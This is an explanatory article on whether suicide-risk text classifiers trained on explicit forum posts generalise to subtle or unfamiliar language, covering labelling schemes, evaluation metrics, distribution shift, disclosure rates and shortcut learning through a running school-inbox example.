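# Whether suicide-risk text classifiers trained on explicit signals work on subtle or unfamiliar language

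## How suicide-risk text classifiers are built and scored

A suicide-risk text classifier is a computer model that takes a piece of writing, or everything a person has posted, and returns a label or score for suicide risk. Researchers have trained many of these models on posts from public forums, where people in crisis often mention suicide explicitly. *Leveraging Reddit for Suicidal Ideation Detection* (Yeskuatov, Chua and Foo, 2022), a review of 26 studies, describes intended uses beyond forums, such as alerting clinicians when a patient gets worse between appointments or finding people at risk who have never seen a clinician.

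Suppose a team trains a classifier on posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit community for peer support around suicidal thoughts, and a school then runs it on messages to its counselling inbox. One student writes, "Everyone at home would have an easier year without me around." The message doesn't mention suicide or state a wish to die, but a worried friend would probably ask what the student meant. Whether the classifier flags it depends on the training posts, their labels and the cutoff its builders chose. A high test score on other r/SuicideWatch posts is weak evidence that the classifier will judge this message correctly.

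The word "risk" can also mislead, because a text can mention suicide without expressing any danger to its writer, and the severity of what someone expresses is separate from whether that person later comes to harm. Reddit data contain no health outcomes, so Yeskuatov and colleagues advise treating models built on them as detectors of suicidal thoughts, not predictors of attempts.

### Collecting and labelling the text

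*Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (Feng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical starting point. The data came from a public competition, the IEEE BigData 2026 Cup, for which trained annotators assigned each of 1,635 r/SuicideWatch posts by 153 users to one of four levels. *Indicator* means no explicit mention of suicide. *Ideation* means explicit suicidal expression without a plan, *Behavior* adds a plan or self-harm, and *Attempt* covers a recent or past suicide attempt. Indicator was the most common level, with 611 posts, and Attempt the least common, with 114.

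These levels draw on the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a clinical instrument that grades suicidal thoughts and behaviour. *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011), by Kelly Posner and colleagues, sets out a five-point scale for the severity of ideation. The points are a wish to be dead (1), active but unspecific thoughts (2), thoughts that include a method (3), thoughts with some intent to act (4), and intent with a plan (5). Other parts of the instrument cover the intensity of the thoughts, suicidal behaviour, and the physical harm from any attempt. Posner's team tested the instrument on 124 adolescents with a recent attempt, 312 adolescents with depression and 237 adults in psychiatric emergencies. In the first group, adolescents whose suicidal thoughts had included intent were more likely to attempt suicide during the study.

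The validation of the C-SSRS does not extend to post labels based on its categories, because annotators have only the post. A clinician using the scale can also ask follow-up questions, talk to the family and check the records.

The categories also had to be adapted for a forum. In *Characterization of time-variant and time-invariant assessment of suicidality*, Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues (2021) added a "supportive" category for people who recount their own past suicidal thoughts to help someone else, because the scale, applied literally, would class them as having ideation. They also added "suicide indication" for people who mention known risk factors, such as divorce or bereavement, without expressing a desire to harm themselves. Four psychiatrists labelled 500 users on this scheme, with a group agreement of 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When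 the psychiatrists then labelled individual posts, they disagreed so much about the 52 "indication" users that the team removed them. The remaining 448 users are probably an easier test than the original 500, because the removed users were borderline cases of explicit language.

That boundary is still unclear in the 2026 competition data. Feng and colleagues define Indicator as the absence of an explicit mention, but the instructions they gave their models describe it as risk factors without suicidal thoughts. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (Shelat, Salvi and colleagues, 2026), which used the same posts, describes it as a post that concerns suicide but shows no risk to the writer. The student's message belongs at the lowest level under the first definition. Under the other two, its level depends on whether the annotator thinks it expresses a suicidal thought.

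Expert labels are slow to produce, so many datasets use labels that are easier to get. *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (Shing and colleagues, 2018) compared clinicians with paid online workers. *CLPsych 2019 Shared Task* (Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues, 2019), which describes a research competition on that dataset, reports agreement of 0.81 among experts and 0.55 among crowd workers, whose mistakes tended to overstate risk. Other teams use a proxy label in place of a clinical assessment, usually based on the forum where a post appeared. They count every r/SuicideWatch post as suicidal and every post from some other community as safe. One set of 232,074 posts uses r/teenagers for the safe half. *Hierarchical Dual-Head Model for Suicide Risk Assessment via MentalRoBERTa* (2025) uses a newer method, in which several language models vote on the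 label.

A risk label can apply to a post or to a person. Of the 26 studies that Yeskuatov and colleagues reviewed, 8 made predictions about posts and 18 about users, usually by joining all of a user's posts into one document. *Suicidal Comment Tree Dataset* (2025) makes a good argument that a single post often contains too little information to judge risk, so each case in that dataset contains several posts and comments by one user in chronological order. But a user-level label does not apply to any particular sentence, and a person at severe risk may have written mostly about skincare or accounting. Good performance on months of someone's posts therefore does not show that a model can judge a single message.

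### Three families of model

The simplest systems look for words on a list. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Suicidal Ideation Detection*, give "suicide", "depressed" and "feel alone" as examples of listed terms. Word-count models go a step further and learn a weight for each word from labelled posts. The commonest input in the Reddit review, used in 14 of the 26 studies, was TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a post and the rarer it is across the whole collection. Logistic regression then turns the weighted counts into a score between 0 and 1:

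score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is the TF-IDF value of one word, each w is the weight training gave that word, and b is a constant. For the student's message, the sum runs over "everyone", "home", "easier", "year" and a few others. None of these words is alarming alone, and a model that scores each word separately can't represent what they mean together.

Encoders such as BERT represent each word by a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. Developers first train the encoder on a large body of unlabelled text. Researchers then fine-tune it, which means adding an output layer and adjusting the model on labelled posts. This removes the word-order problem, but the labelled posts still determine which differences in wording count. Ji and colleagues warned that some neural methods may learn only statistical cues. On the four risk levels in the 2026 data, Feng and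 colleagues got a score of 0.76 from MentalRoBERTa, an encoder for mental-health text, and 0.84 from an average of two much larger language models after fine-tuning on the same kind of labels. (The score is weighted F1, a measure explained below.)

A prompted language model needs no training on labelled risk data. Its user writes instructions, perhaps with a definition of each level, and the model returns a rating. Feng and colleagues tried this on a related task, recognising 24 risk and protective factors such as hopelessness and poor social support. Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model, scored 0.65 with instructions alone and 0.72 after fine-tuning, while a fine-tuned MentalRoBERTa scored 0.45. Shelat and colleagues found that giving a model the codebook's description of each factor raised its score from 0.38 to 0.62, with the model's size and training data unchanged. These results are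 for recognising factors in posts from one forum, so they don't show which family of classifier would do best with the school's messages.

### Thresholds and error counts

Most classifiers give each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. Lowering the threshold misses fewer people at risk but raises more false alarms. Yeskuatov and colleagues consider false alarms more tolerable than missed cases. Zirikly and colleagues point out that simply flagging people as at risk would identify far more people than clinicians could see. Both points are sound, so the choice of threshold depends on staffing and the consequences of errors as much as on statistics.

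Thresholds are also easy to set wrongly. Shelat and colleagues set theirs using the scores of single models, then applied them to the averaged scores of five models, which fell in a narrower range. Correcting the mismatch added 0.0137 to their factor score, more than any other change to the finished system.

The following invented example has 1,000 test posts and one threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
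|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at risk | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Labelled not at risk | 80 | 620 | 700 |

The *base rate* is the share of positive cases, here 300 in 1,000, or 30%. *Recall* is the share of positive cases that the model flags, here 240 of 300, or 0.80. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are positive, here 240 of 320, or 0.75. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 / (0.75 + 0.80) = 0.77.

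Each class has its own F1, which is 0.90 for the "not at risk" class in the table. *Macro F1* is the plain average over classes, here 0.84, while weighted F1 weights each class by how common it is. The choice of metric can change how systems rank. In the 2019 competition, which sorted users into four risk levels, the team with the highest accuracy (0.592) had a macro F1 of only 0.378, because its system classified no low-risk users correctly and almost no moderate-risk ones. The winner had an accuracy of 0.504 and a macro F1 of 0.481.

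*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A model with a high AUC can still make mediocre yes-or-no decisions. One of Feng and colleagues' models had an average AUC of about 0.96 over the 24 factors and a macro F1 of 0.70. It ranked posts well, but turning the ranking into decisions was hard, especially for factors with very few positive examples.

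### Held-out posts and distribution shift

Researchers test classifiers on data held back from training. Feng and colleagues divided their posts into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been used for testing. They kept all of a user's posts in the same group. Shelat and colleagues found that, for the rarest categories, the odds that a post carries a label are 6.2 times as high when the author's other posts carry it. A model could exploit this by recognising the author if that person's posts appeared in both the training and test data.

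Splitting by author therefore tests whether a model works on new people, but those people still post on the same forum in the same period, and the labels come from the same annotation scheme. None of these conditions holds at the school, so the test doesn't show whether the model would work there.

The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability that a text x occurs with the correct label y. Distribution shift means that p(x, y) differs between the training data and the data the model is used on. Since p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x), the shift can be in how often each text occurs, p(x), in how likely each label is for a given text, p(y | x), or in both.

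A change in p(x), the distribution of input texts, means that the classifier receives different kinds of text from those it was trained on. Reddit allows posts of up to 40,000 characters, and people on r/SuicideWatch write to strangers who expect them to discuss suicide. A student writing two lines to a counsellor may only hint at it. A clinician might judge that hint the same way in either place, but the model was trained on few examples like it.

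A change in p(y) is a change in the base rate. In the 2026 data, 63% of posts are above the lowest risk level, a far higher share than in any ordinary school inbox. Even if recall and the false-alarm rate stayed as they are in the table above, precision would drop from 0.75 to about 0.18 at a base rate of 3%.

A change in p(y | x) means that the same words carry a different label. "I want to die" is usually a disclosure on a crisis forum but usually a joke in a group chat after an embarrassing presentation. Different labelling rules can cause the same change. A message that describes past suicidal thoughts to comfort someone can count as "ideation" under one scheme and "supportive" under another. These changes tend to occur together when a classifier is used in a new setting. For example, a lower base rate by itself makes an ambiguous sentence less likely to come from someone at risk.

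A held-out score estimates a classifier's average performance on the training distribution. Adding test posts from the same forum as the training data makes that estimate more precise, but does not show how performance would change where explicit wording is less common. Suppose a model flags 90% of at-risk texts with explicit wording and 10% of those without it. If 5% of the at-risk texts on the forum lack explicit wording, the model's recall there is 0.86. In a setting where 60% lack it, the same model's recall is 0.42.

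The labels can hide it further. If the codebook assigns the lowest level to every post without an explicit mention, a model that gives the student's message its lowest rating is scored as correct.

For their competition, Zirikly and colleagues used crowd labels for both training and testing, although they expected expert labels to be closer to the truth. They did so partly to spare entrants the difficulty of training on one kind of label and being tested on the other. One task asked for risk ratings based only on users' everyday posts. The best official macro F1 on that task was 0.268, compared with 0.481 on a task that used r/SuicideWatch posts. This gap is not good evidence of a failure of transfer, because entrants also trained on everyday posts for the lower-scoring task, and its score averaged over three risk levels rather than four.

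Feng and colleagues caution that their results may not hold on other platforms, in other populations or periods, or in clinics, and they call for testing on external data before anyone considers deployment. For the school, that data would be labelled messages from an inbox like its own.

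## What explicit, implicit and undisclosed suicidal thoughts are

To label the messages in its inbox, the school would need a rule for what counts as suicidal expression. An *explicit signal* is wording that directly states suicidal thoughts, plans or acts, such as "I want to die". An *implicit signal* is wording that suggests suicidal thinking without stating it. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The world would be better off without me", which is close to what the student wrote. Suicidal thoughts are *undisclosed* when a person has them but the text contains neither kind of signal.

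Readers can look for explicit and implicit signals of suicidal thoughts in a text, but they can't tell from it whether the writer has undisclosed ones. A message about a timetable clash reads the same whether or not the writer is suicidal. Disclosure also depends on the audience, since a student may tell her sister about her suicidal thoughts and then write to the school only about homework.

Explicitness also depends partly on the reader. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) consulted ten mental-health experts in Singapore for *VEILED-SH*, a dataset of indirect expressions of distress. The experts pointed to youth slang such as "sewer slide" for suicide. A teenager may read that as a plain statement, while a counsellor who doesn't know the slang could miss it.

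Some researchers use "implicit" to mean something other than indirect wording. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write test messages modelled on the Death/Suicide Implicit Association Test and on automatic negative thoughts. The association test measures how quickly people pair words about themselves with words about life or death. Automatic negative thoughts include treating one failure as proof of being a total failure. "Implicit" here refers to mental processes a person may be unaware of, whereas someone who hints at suicidal thoughts may be fully aware of them. The association test also relies on reaction times, so it doesn't show that a paragraph imitating the same pattern expresses suicidal thinking. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals*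 (2025) uses the term more broadly still, to include how people engage with other users' posts. A good score on "implicit ideation" can therefore refer to quite different abilities.

### Explicitness, severity and imminence

Explicitness is how directly a text expresses a thought. Severity is how far the thinking has gone, such as from a wish to be dead to a plan, and imminence is how soon the person might act. "I wish I wasn't here" is a fairly direct statement of *passive ideation*, a wish to be dead or not to exist, without a plan to act. "Thank you for everything, please look after each other" doesn't mention death, but if the writer means it as a final goodbye, someone should try to reach them immediately.

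Some labelling schemes merge explicitness with severity. *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025) defines its four levels much as Feng and colleagues do, so a post without explicit suicidal expression gets the lowest level. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, use the same four level names for a psychiatrist's ratings of Reddit posts, but place feeling like a burden at the second level and saying goodbye at the top. The calm farewell would get the lowest label under the first scheme and could get the highest under the second. A model that had learned one scheme perfectly could therefore score poorly when tested against the other.

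Explicit wording and urgency often occur together. Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, compared 312 hotline chats involving imminent risk with 2,997 involving more general suicide risk. They counted phrases linked to psychological themes and fitted a logistic regression. Language about a specific plan and intent raised the odds that a chat was in the imminent group (odds ratio 1.77), while language about being a burden lowered them slightly (0.88).

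This doesn't make burdensomeness a sign of safety, because the comparison group was also at risk. The result is also partly circular, because a chat counted as imminent risk when volunteers and their supervisors decided, during the conversation, to involve the police or a child protection service. The model therefore learned the language associated with decisions to escalate, and any urgent but indirect chat that staff misjudged would count as general risk. Even so, the model separated the groups only moderately, with an AUC of 0.69.

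### Cases that wording alone does not settle

The messages below are invented, apart from the exam complaint, which is a stock example in this literature.

| Message | Why it is hard to label | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbole: "This exam is killing me." | The words mention death, but the likely subject is stress. | Whether the writer's other messages are about the exam or about life in general |
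| Dark humour: "My gravestone can say 'finally, some quiet'." | People sometimes joke about things they mean. | Whether such jokes are normal for this writer, and the answer to a direct question |
| Quotation: "'No reason left to stay', and then the drums come in." | The words belong to a songwriter. | The song, and whether the writer applies the line to their own life |
| Fiction: "Mara decided nobody would notice if she never came back." | The thought belongs to a character. | The assignment, and whether Mara's situation resembles the writer's |
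| Concern for a friend: "My friend says she doesn't want to be alive." | The signal is explicit but concerns someone else. | Who and where the friend is, and how the writer is coping |
| Recovery story: "Two years ago I wanted to die. I'm glad I got help." | The signal is explicit but concerns the past. | Whether the thoughts have returned |
| Burdensomeness: "Everyone at home would have an easier year without me around." | "Without me" could mean moving out or dying. | What the writer meant, and whether they have thought about dying |
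| Farewell: "Thank you for everything. Please look after each other." | The writer may be changing schools or saying a final goodbye. | Whether the writer is leaving for an ordinary reason, and whether anyone can reach them now |

Finding the song usually shows that a statement is a quotation, although people also quote lyrics because the words fit how they feel. When someone seems to be calling themselves a burden or saying goodbye, it will often be necessary to ask them what they mean. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), which studies real conversations with mental-health AI, gives a useful checklist for unclear statements, covering whether a statement is literal or metaphorical, about a situation or life itself, current or past, and isolated or part of a pattern.

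People often use suicidal language in jokes and hyperbole. Burnap, Colombo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter*, collected most of their tweets by searching for 62 words and phrases that suggested suicidal intent. The rest mentioned people whose suicides had been in the news. Crowd workers judged that 13% of the 816 final tweets showed possible suicidal intent and 30% were flippant. The others were news reports, memorials, campaigns, offers of support and unrelated tweets. The researchers did not check these labels with the people who wrote the tweets. They had started with 1,000 tweets and discarded those on which fewer than three in four annotators agreed, so the hardest cases are missing.

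Practitioners disagree about unclear messages too. Tan and colleagues had three clinicians and three peer supporters label the same 30 messages. On average, pairs of clinicians shared 55% of the labels that either had chosen, and pairs of peer supporters shared 51%. The labels covered the recommended response as well as the message's meaning, so the practitioners may have agreed more about meaning alone. For unclear messages, Tan and colleagues sensibly ask annotators to label what the message supports, without inferring a clinical state that it doesn't express. Annotators can also answer "Unknown" when a message doesn't show why the person wrote it.

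### Content, rated risk and later behaviour

Three people could check a classifier's verdict on the student's message and reach different conclusions without any of them being wrong. A moderator checks whether the text is about suicide, a psychiatrist assesses how much risk the student seems to be in, and a researcher with access to hospital records checks whether the student later attempted suicide.

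Papers often use "suicide risk" for all of these. Krishnan and colleagues point out that a rating of how harmful a post is to its readers can't replace a rating of the danger to its author. A post that encourages others to harm themselves may come from someone in no danger, and a quiet goodbye may come from someone in danger but harm nobody who reads it. They also state that their own labels record one psychiatrist's judgements of single posts and contain no information about what happened to the people who wrote them.

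*Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* (García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of models that use psychological information and found the same inconsistency. Some models predicted labels on posts, while others predicted questionnaire scores or people's answers to direct questions. None of the 18 studies tested its predictions against later deaths.

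The choice of target seems to affect the scores. Reported AUCs ranged from 0.88 to 0.995 when the target came from annotated posts or existing text datasets, and from 0.61 to 0.87 when researchers had asked people about their suicidal thoughts. This may be because a model can more easily reproduce a judgement someone made from the text than detect whether the writer had suicidal thoughts. But the studies also differed in their samples, and several of the high scores came from artificially balanced data. García-Martínez and colleagues rated 13 of the studies at high risk of bias and 5 at unclear risk, so the comparison is only suggestive.

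Later suicidal behaviour is hard to predict even with much more information than a post contains. *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts* (Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Franklin and colleagues of 50 years of research on risk factors. Predictions from demographic, psychological and medical factors had AUCs of 0.56 to 0.58, only slightly better than chance.

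Some evidence links particular wording to behaviour. Burnap and colleagues describe a study of Twitter users in their early twenties in which tweeting "want to commit suicide" was strongly associated with having ever attempted suicide. "Want to die" had a weaker association, perhaps because people also use it after a bad day. The study measured past attempts, so it doesn't show that either phrase predicts a future one.

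### What ordinary Facebook posts reveal

Ophir and colleagues tested whether everyday writing contains information about suicidal thoughts that people have reported elsewhere. They recruited US adults through a crowdwork site. The 1,002 people in the final sample had answered C-SSRS questions and shared up to a year of Facebook posts, 83,292 in total. Of these, 361 people reported at least passive ideation, including 132 who reported a method, intention or plan.

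The team built two neural networks. The first predicted suicide risk directly from a user's posts. The second also learned to predict the user's personality traits, then problems such as loneliness and worry, then depression and anxiety, and used these estimates in its final prediction. The researchers supplied the questionnaire scores only during training. They tested both models using only posts from users who were not in the training data.

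For any suicidal ideation, the AUC was 0.62 for the first model and 0.75 for the second. For the smaller high-risk group, the AUCs were 0.63 and 0.70. These figures are not directly comparable with the much lower ones in the 2017 meta-analysis, which concerned later thoughts and behaviour, because the Facebook models estimated answers people had already given.

The researchers then examined the posts of 33 users whom the second model had correctly flagged. They found 72 uses of "suicide", "kill", "die" and related forms, only one of them in a message directly about suicide. Typical examples were "my back is killing me" and a complaint about cramps. The words that best distinguished these users included "bad", "cry", "sick" and "hospital", while those that best distinguished users the model had correctly cleared included "blessed", "wedding" and "church".

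This is good evidence that a model can detect something about suicidality without explicit signals, but weaker evidence that it can interpret implicit ones. Writing "hospital" more often than other people is a correlate, a feature somewhat more common in one group than another, rather than a hint about suicide. A counsellor could ask a student what "without me around" meant, but would have little to ask about a slightly high count of medical words.

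The word search would also have missed a direct statement such as "I don't want to be here", and it covered only the test round in which the model had done best. The model averaged each person's posts into one representation, and the researchers excluded anyone with fewer than ten posts, so the result doesn't apply to a single message. The 36% rate of suicidal ideation was unusually high, and the study did not follow users to see who later attempted or died by suicide.

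### How often people deny or withhold suicidal thoughts

Papers on implicit language, such as the one by Song and colleagues, often cite a finding that 78% of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their last communication. The finding comes from *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide* (Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs, 2003), which reviewed the hospital charts of 76 patients who had died by suicide, or been left in a vegetative state by an attempt, while in hospital or soon after discharge.

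Only 50 of the 76 charts recorded what the patient had last said about suicidal thoughts, so the 78% who denied them were 39 patients. If none of the other 26 had denied such thoughts, the share would be 51%; if all of them had, it would be 86%. The sample covers only psychiatric inpatients speaking to hospital staff, not people who die by suicide in general. Thirty of the 76 had been admitted because of suicidal ideation, so many had been open about it earlier. The figure also gives little support for better detection of implicit language, because a flat "no" may contain no hint of suicidal thoughts.

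The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients who died were more likely to deny suicidal thoughts than patients who survived. Busch and colleagues concluded that a denial alone is not a reliable basis for judging risk. The instructions in *Beyond Simulations* instead treat an explicit denial of intent as strongly protective unless there is clear planning, contradictory behaviour or a pattern of escalation. Both positions could be partly right, because people who give a denial may be at lower risk on average even if denials are common among the few who die. But the exceptions only help if these signs appear in the conversation, and a person hiding their intent may hide them too.

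People who deny suicidal thoughts to a clinician may tell someone else. Psychiatric News, reporting on the inpatient study, noted that people planning suicide are much more likely to tell those close to them. Busch and colleagues also cite older research in which 33% of people who died by suicide had made direct threats in their final month. Including less direct communications raised the figure to 55%. The difference roughly indicates how much indirect language might add. But it relies on other people's memories, and Busch and colleagues warn that a joke about death can look like suicidal ideation in hindsight.

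Another common figure is that 45.9% of people who have had suicidal thoughts or behaviour disclose them. It comes from *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, a meta-analysis by Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues of 94 studies with 1,044,629 participants. The 95% confidence interval for the average was 41.9% to 49.9%, but the prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, ran from 12.3% to 81.8%, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen in any one school. Removing outliers narrowed the prediction interval to 35.8–55.7%, but left only 33 of the 94 studies.

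Individual surveys vary as one would expect:

- In *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults*, 48% of 719 adults with suicidal thoughts in the past year had not disclosed them.
- In *Suicidal ideation disclosure*, a survey of 1,616 Australian adults recruited through social media, 39% had told nobody.
- In *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors*, 57 of 76 adolescents with a history of suicidal thoughts, or 75%, had told at least one person. They came from a clinical sample.

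Hallford and colleagues found that disclosure was less common among people who died by suicide than in community samples, and more common in writing online than in speech. The higher rate online is encouraging for text classifiers, although people who post about their thoughts may differ from those who don't. Healthed's *Most people thinking about suicide don’t tell anyone*, a summary by one of the researchers, reports that close to 60% of people who died by suicide had no documented disclosure, though some of them may have told a person who never reported it.

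These percentages don't measure what share of at-risk people show signs of suicidal thoughts in their writing. Someone who has confided in a friend counts as having disclosed suicidal thoughts, even if every message they send to the school is about homework.

### The limit on what a model can detect

Let S = 1 mean that a writer has suicidal thoughts, and let x be the text they send. A classifier that receives only x can do no better than estimate p(S = 1 | x), the probability of suicidal thoughts given that text. If students with and without suicidal thoughts are equally likely to send x, then

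p(S = 1 | x) = p(S = 1)

and reading the message leaves the estimate at the base rate. Neither a larger model nor more training data can change this. The school would need more information about the student, which could come from earlier messages, from people who know them, or from a direct question.

Suppose 100 students with suicidal thoughts each send the inbox one message. Thirty state their thoughts, 30 hint at them, and 40 write about timetables exactly as other students do. A classifier that catches 90% of the explicit messages and 10% of the implicit ones finds 30 students. An ideal reader finds the 60 who state or hint at their thoughts. Better training could close that gap, but it could not distinguish the other 40 from students without suicidal thoughts who ask the same questions about timetables. Ophir and colleagues' results suggest that real messages are seldom completely uninformative,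 especially over a year, but a classifier using weak correlates would find few of those 40 students without also flagging many who have no suicidal thoughts.

The school could easily overlook the 40. If annotators label the messages by reading them, they will mark 60 as positive and 40 as negative. The ideal reader then has a recall of 1.00 against the labels but 0.60 against what the students were thinking.

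## How training data teach a classifier to rely on obvious words

A classifier would need many examples of indirect language to find the 30 students who only hint at suicidal thoughts, and the usual ways of collecting data supply few. They also produce positive and negative examples with differences that are easy to learn. Such a difference is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The word "suicide" is the most obvious shortcut, but topic, slang and post length can also be shortcuts.

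### Keyword searches

Few social-media posts express suicidal thoughts, so searching for likely words finds them much faster than reading posts at random. In *Learning from various labeling strategies for suicide-related messages on social media*, Liu, Homan and colleagues (2017) began with about 1.7 million tweets from the six months before and after the death of the actor Robin Williams. Each contained at least one of seven search terms, such as "suicide", "depression" or "seek help". The team combined these with ordinary tweets from three US cities, searched the pool for phrases such as "want to die" and "can't go on", and picked 2,000 matching tweets at random for labelling.

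After two rounds of labelling, only about 8% of the 2,000 tweets fell into the category for suicidal thoughts, so the filter let through a lot of irrelevant material. The tweets it excluded are a bigger problem for implicit language. The student's message about an easier year contains none of the phrases the team lists, so if someone had tweeted it, the annotators would probably never have seen it. A test set collected through the same filter would also lack messages like this.

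### Forum membership

Some datasets label posts by the forum they came from, which requires no search terms. The best-known one pairs r/SuicideWatch with r/teenagers. Song and colleagues' cleaned and balanced version has 231,998 posts, 116,032 from r/SuicideWatch and 115,966 from r/teenagers. They describe it as dominated by explicit suicidal ideation. They fine-tuned a BERT model on 80% of the posts, and it had an F1 of 0.974 on held-out posts, but its recall was lower on a separate set of posts with implicit ideation.

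That score is hard to interpret, because the two forums differ in much more than suicidal thinking. People of any age post on r/SuicideWatch to ask strangers for help with suicidal thoughts, while members of r/teenagers are mostly young and post about school, crushes, games and anything else. A model could do well on the held-out posts just by learning to recognise teenagers' everyday chat.

This shortcut can make the classifier underestimate risk at the school, because its teenage students write about exams, teachers and siblings, and those subjects resemble the safe half of the training data. A student who mentions suicidal thoughts in the middle of a message about homework might get a lower score than an adult who used the same sentence on its own. Some labels are also wrong. Someone who posts in r/SuicideWatch to encourage others counts as suicidal, and a 15-year-old who tells r/teenagers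 about wanting to die counts as safe.

Having people read the posts corrects mistakes like these but doesn't necessarily add implicit language. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) includes 37,821 posts from r/SuicideWatch and other communities, including r/bipolar, r/socialanxiety and r/geopolitics. The communities for people in distress make this a harder comparison than r/teenagers does. Two coders labelled every post, but their rubric reserves the suicidal category for overt intention, past attempts or concrete planning, and the other category for public matters and casual conversation. The student's message fits neither. Some indirect wording does occur in the data. The researchers list "just a burden" among the phrases they consider strongly indicative of suicidal ideation, but the rubric gives a coder no clear reason to mark a post as suicidal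 on that phrase alone.

### Self-reported diagnoses

Research on depression, which shares many methods with research on suicide risk, often starts from people who announce a diagnosis online. For *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums*, Yates, Cohan and Goharian (2017) searched Reddit for statements such as "I was just diagnosed with depression". Three annotators checked each statement to exclude hypotheticals, denials and quotations of other people. The comparison users had never posted in a mental-health forum or used a term related to depression or mental health.

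With groups chosen like this, any mention of depression would have revealed which group a user belonged to. The team therefore deleted all of the diagnosed users' posts that mentioned depression or appeared in a mental-health forum. They also matched the groups by the forums people used and how often they posted. The final dataset had 9,210 diagnosed users and 107,274 controls.

These precautions remove the most obvious shortcut, but they don't change who is in the sample. Yates and colleagues acknowledge that they captured only people who report a diagnosis and couldn't verify the reports. *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* argues that someone who openly reveals a diagnosis isn't trying to conceal it, and so probably isn't one of the undiagnosed people screening is supposed to find. Such people may also tweet more about their disorder,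 which would make it look easier to detect than it is. Accuracy was substantially worse when researchers identified people by their membership of a mental-health forum and analysed only what they wrote elsewhere.

*Exploring Profiles of Cognitive Distortions Associated with Mental Health Disorders* (2026) still uses this method. It relies on Reddit users whom an earlier team found through diagnosis statements, again without their posts about mental health. Suicide datasets have a similar bias because they draw on people willing to write "I'm suicidal" on a public forum, while the school is most worried about students who are unwilling to say so.

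### A worked example with two words

A small calculation shows how these habits of collection can cancel out a real hint. Bernoulli naive Bayes is a simple classifier that notes whether each word on a list is present in a post or absent from it. It treats the words as independent of one another within each class. Suppose that the list has two words, that the classes are the same size, and that the words occur in the following shares of the training posts:

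| | Posts labelled at risk | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "suicide" | 50% | 0.5% |
| Contains "burden" | 4% | 2% |

The classifier calculates the odds that a post belongs to the at-risk class by multiplying together one ratio for each word. Each ratio compares how often posts in the two classes contain the word or, if the word is absent from the post being classified, how often they lack it.

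Post with only "burden": (0.04 / 0.02) × (0.50 / 0.995) = 2 × 0.503 ≈ 1

Post with only "suicide": (0.50 / 0.005) × (0.96 / 0.98) = 100 × 0.980 ≈ 98

The classifier puts the odds that a post is at-risk at about 98 to 1 if it contains "suicide", but only about 1 to 1 if it contains "burden" and not "suicide". "Burden" doubles the odds because it is twice as common in at-risk posts. But half of the at-risk posts contain "suicide" and almost none of the others do, so the absence of that word halves them.

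The logistic regression described earlier adds nothing for absent words, but it can behave the same way because its constant can include the penalty for a missing keyword. With these figures, the equivalent model has a weight of 5.29 for "suicide", a weight of 0.71 for "burden" and a constant of −0.71, so a post with only "burden" gets a score of 0.50.

Odds of 1 to 1 are correct for posts from the training forums, but the model's odds can be wrong when it is used elsewhere. Suppose the school has just held an assembly on suicide prevention. The word "suicide" now appears in 5% of messages from students at risk, most of whom only hint, and in 5% of all other messages, from students asking about the assembly. "Burden" is as common as before. If the classes are still the same size, the correct odds are 2 to 1 for a message with only "burden" and slightly under 1 to 1 for a message with only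 "suicide". The forum-trained model still gives 1 to 1 and 98 to 1, so it ranks the two messages in the wrong order. This example is deliberately extreme, but a smaller change in how often people use the word would push the scores in the same direction.

Real classifiers use thousands of words, and BERT processes them in context, so a hint will rarely cancel out this neatly. But explicit words can still keep a model from learning hints. Logistic regression and BERT learn by adjusting their weights to reduce their errors on the training posts. Once the word "suicide" is enough to give an at-risk post a score of 0.99, hardly any error remains, so the post has almost no further effect on the weights, even if it also contains hints. The model has to learn hints mostly from posts without explicit wording, which the collection methods tend to leave out.

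### Evidence from trained models

Researchers can see this dependence in word-count models by reading the weights. Liu and colleagues trained five support vector machines, one for each of five ways of settling disagreements between annotators. Each model learned one weight for each word or short phrase. In the model that used the crowd workers' majority labels, the largest weights towards "suicidal" were for "suicide" (0.652), "myself" (0.425) and "depression" (0.424). The model that did best on most measures used only tweets with unanimous labels, and its largest weights were for "myself" (0.440) and "suicide" (0.436).

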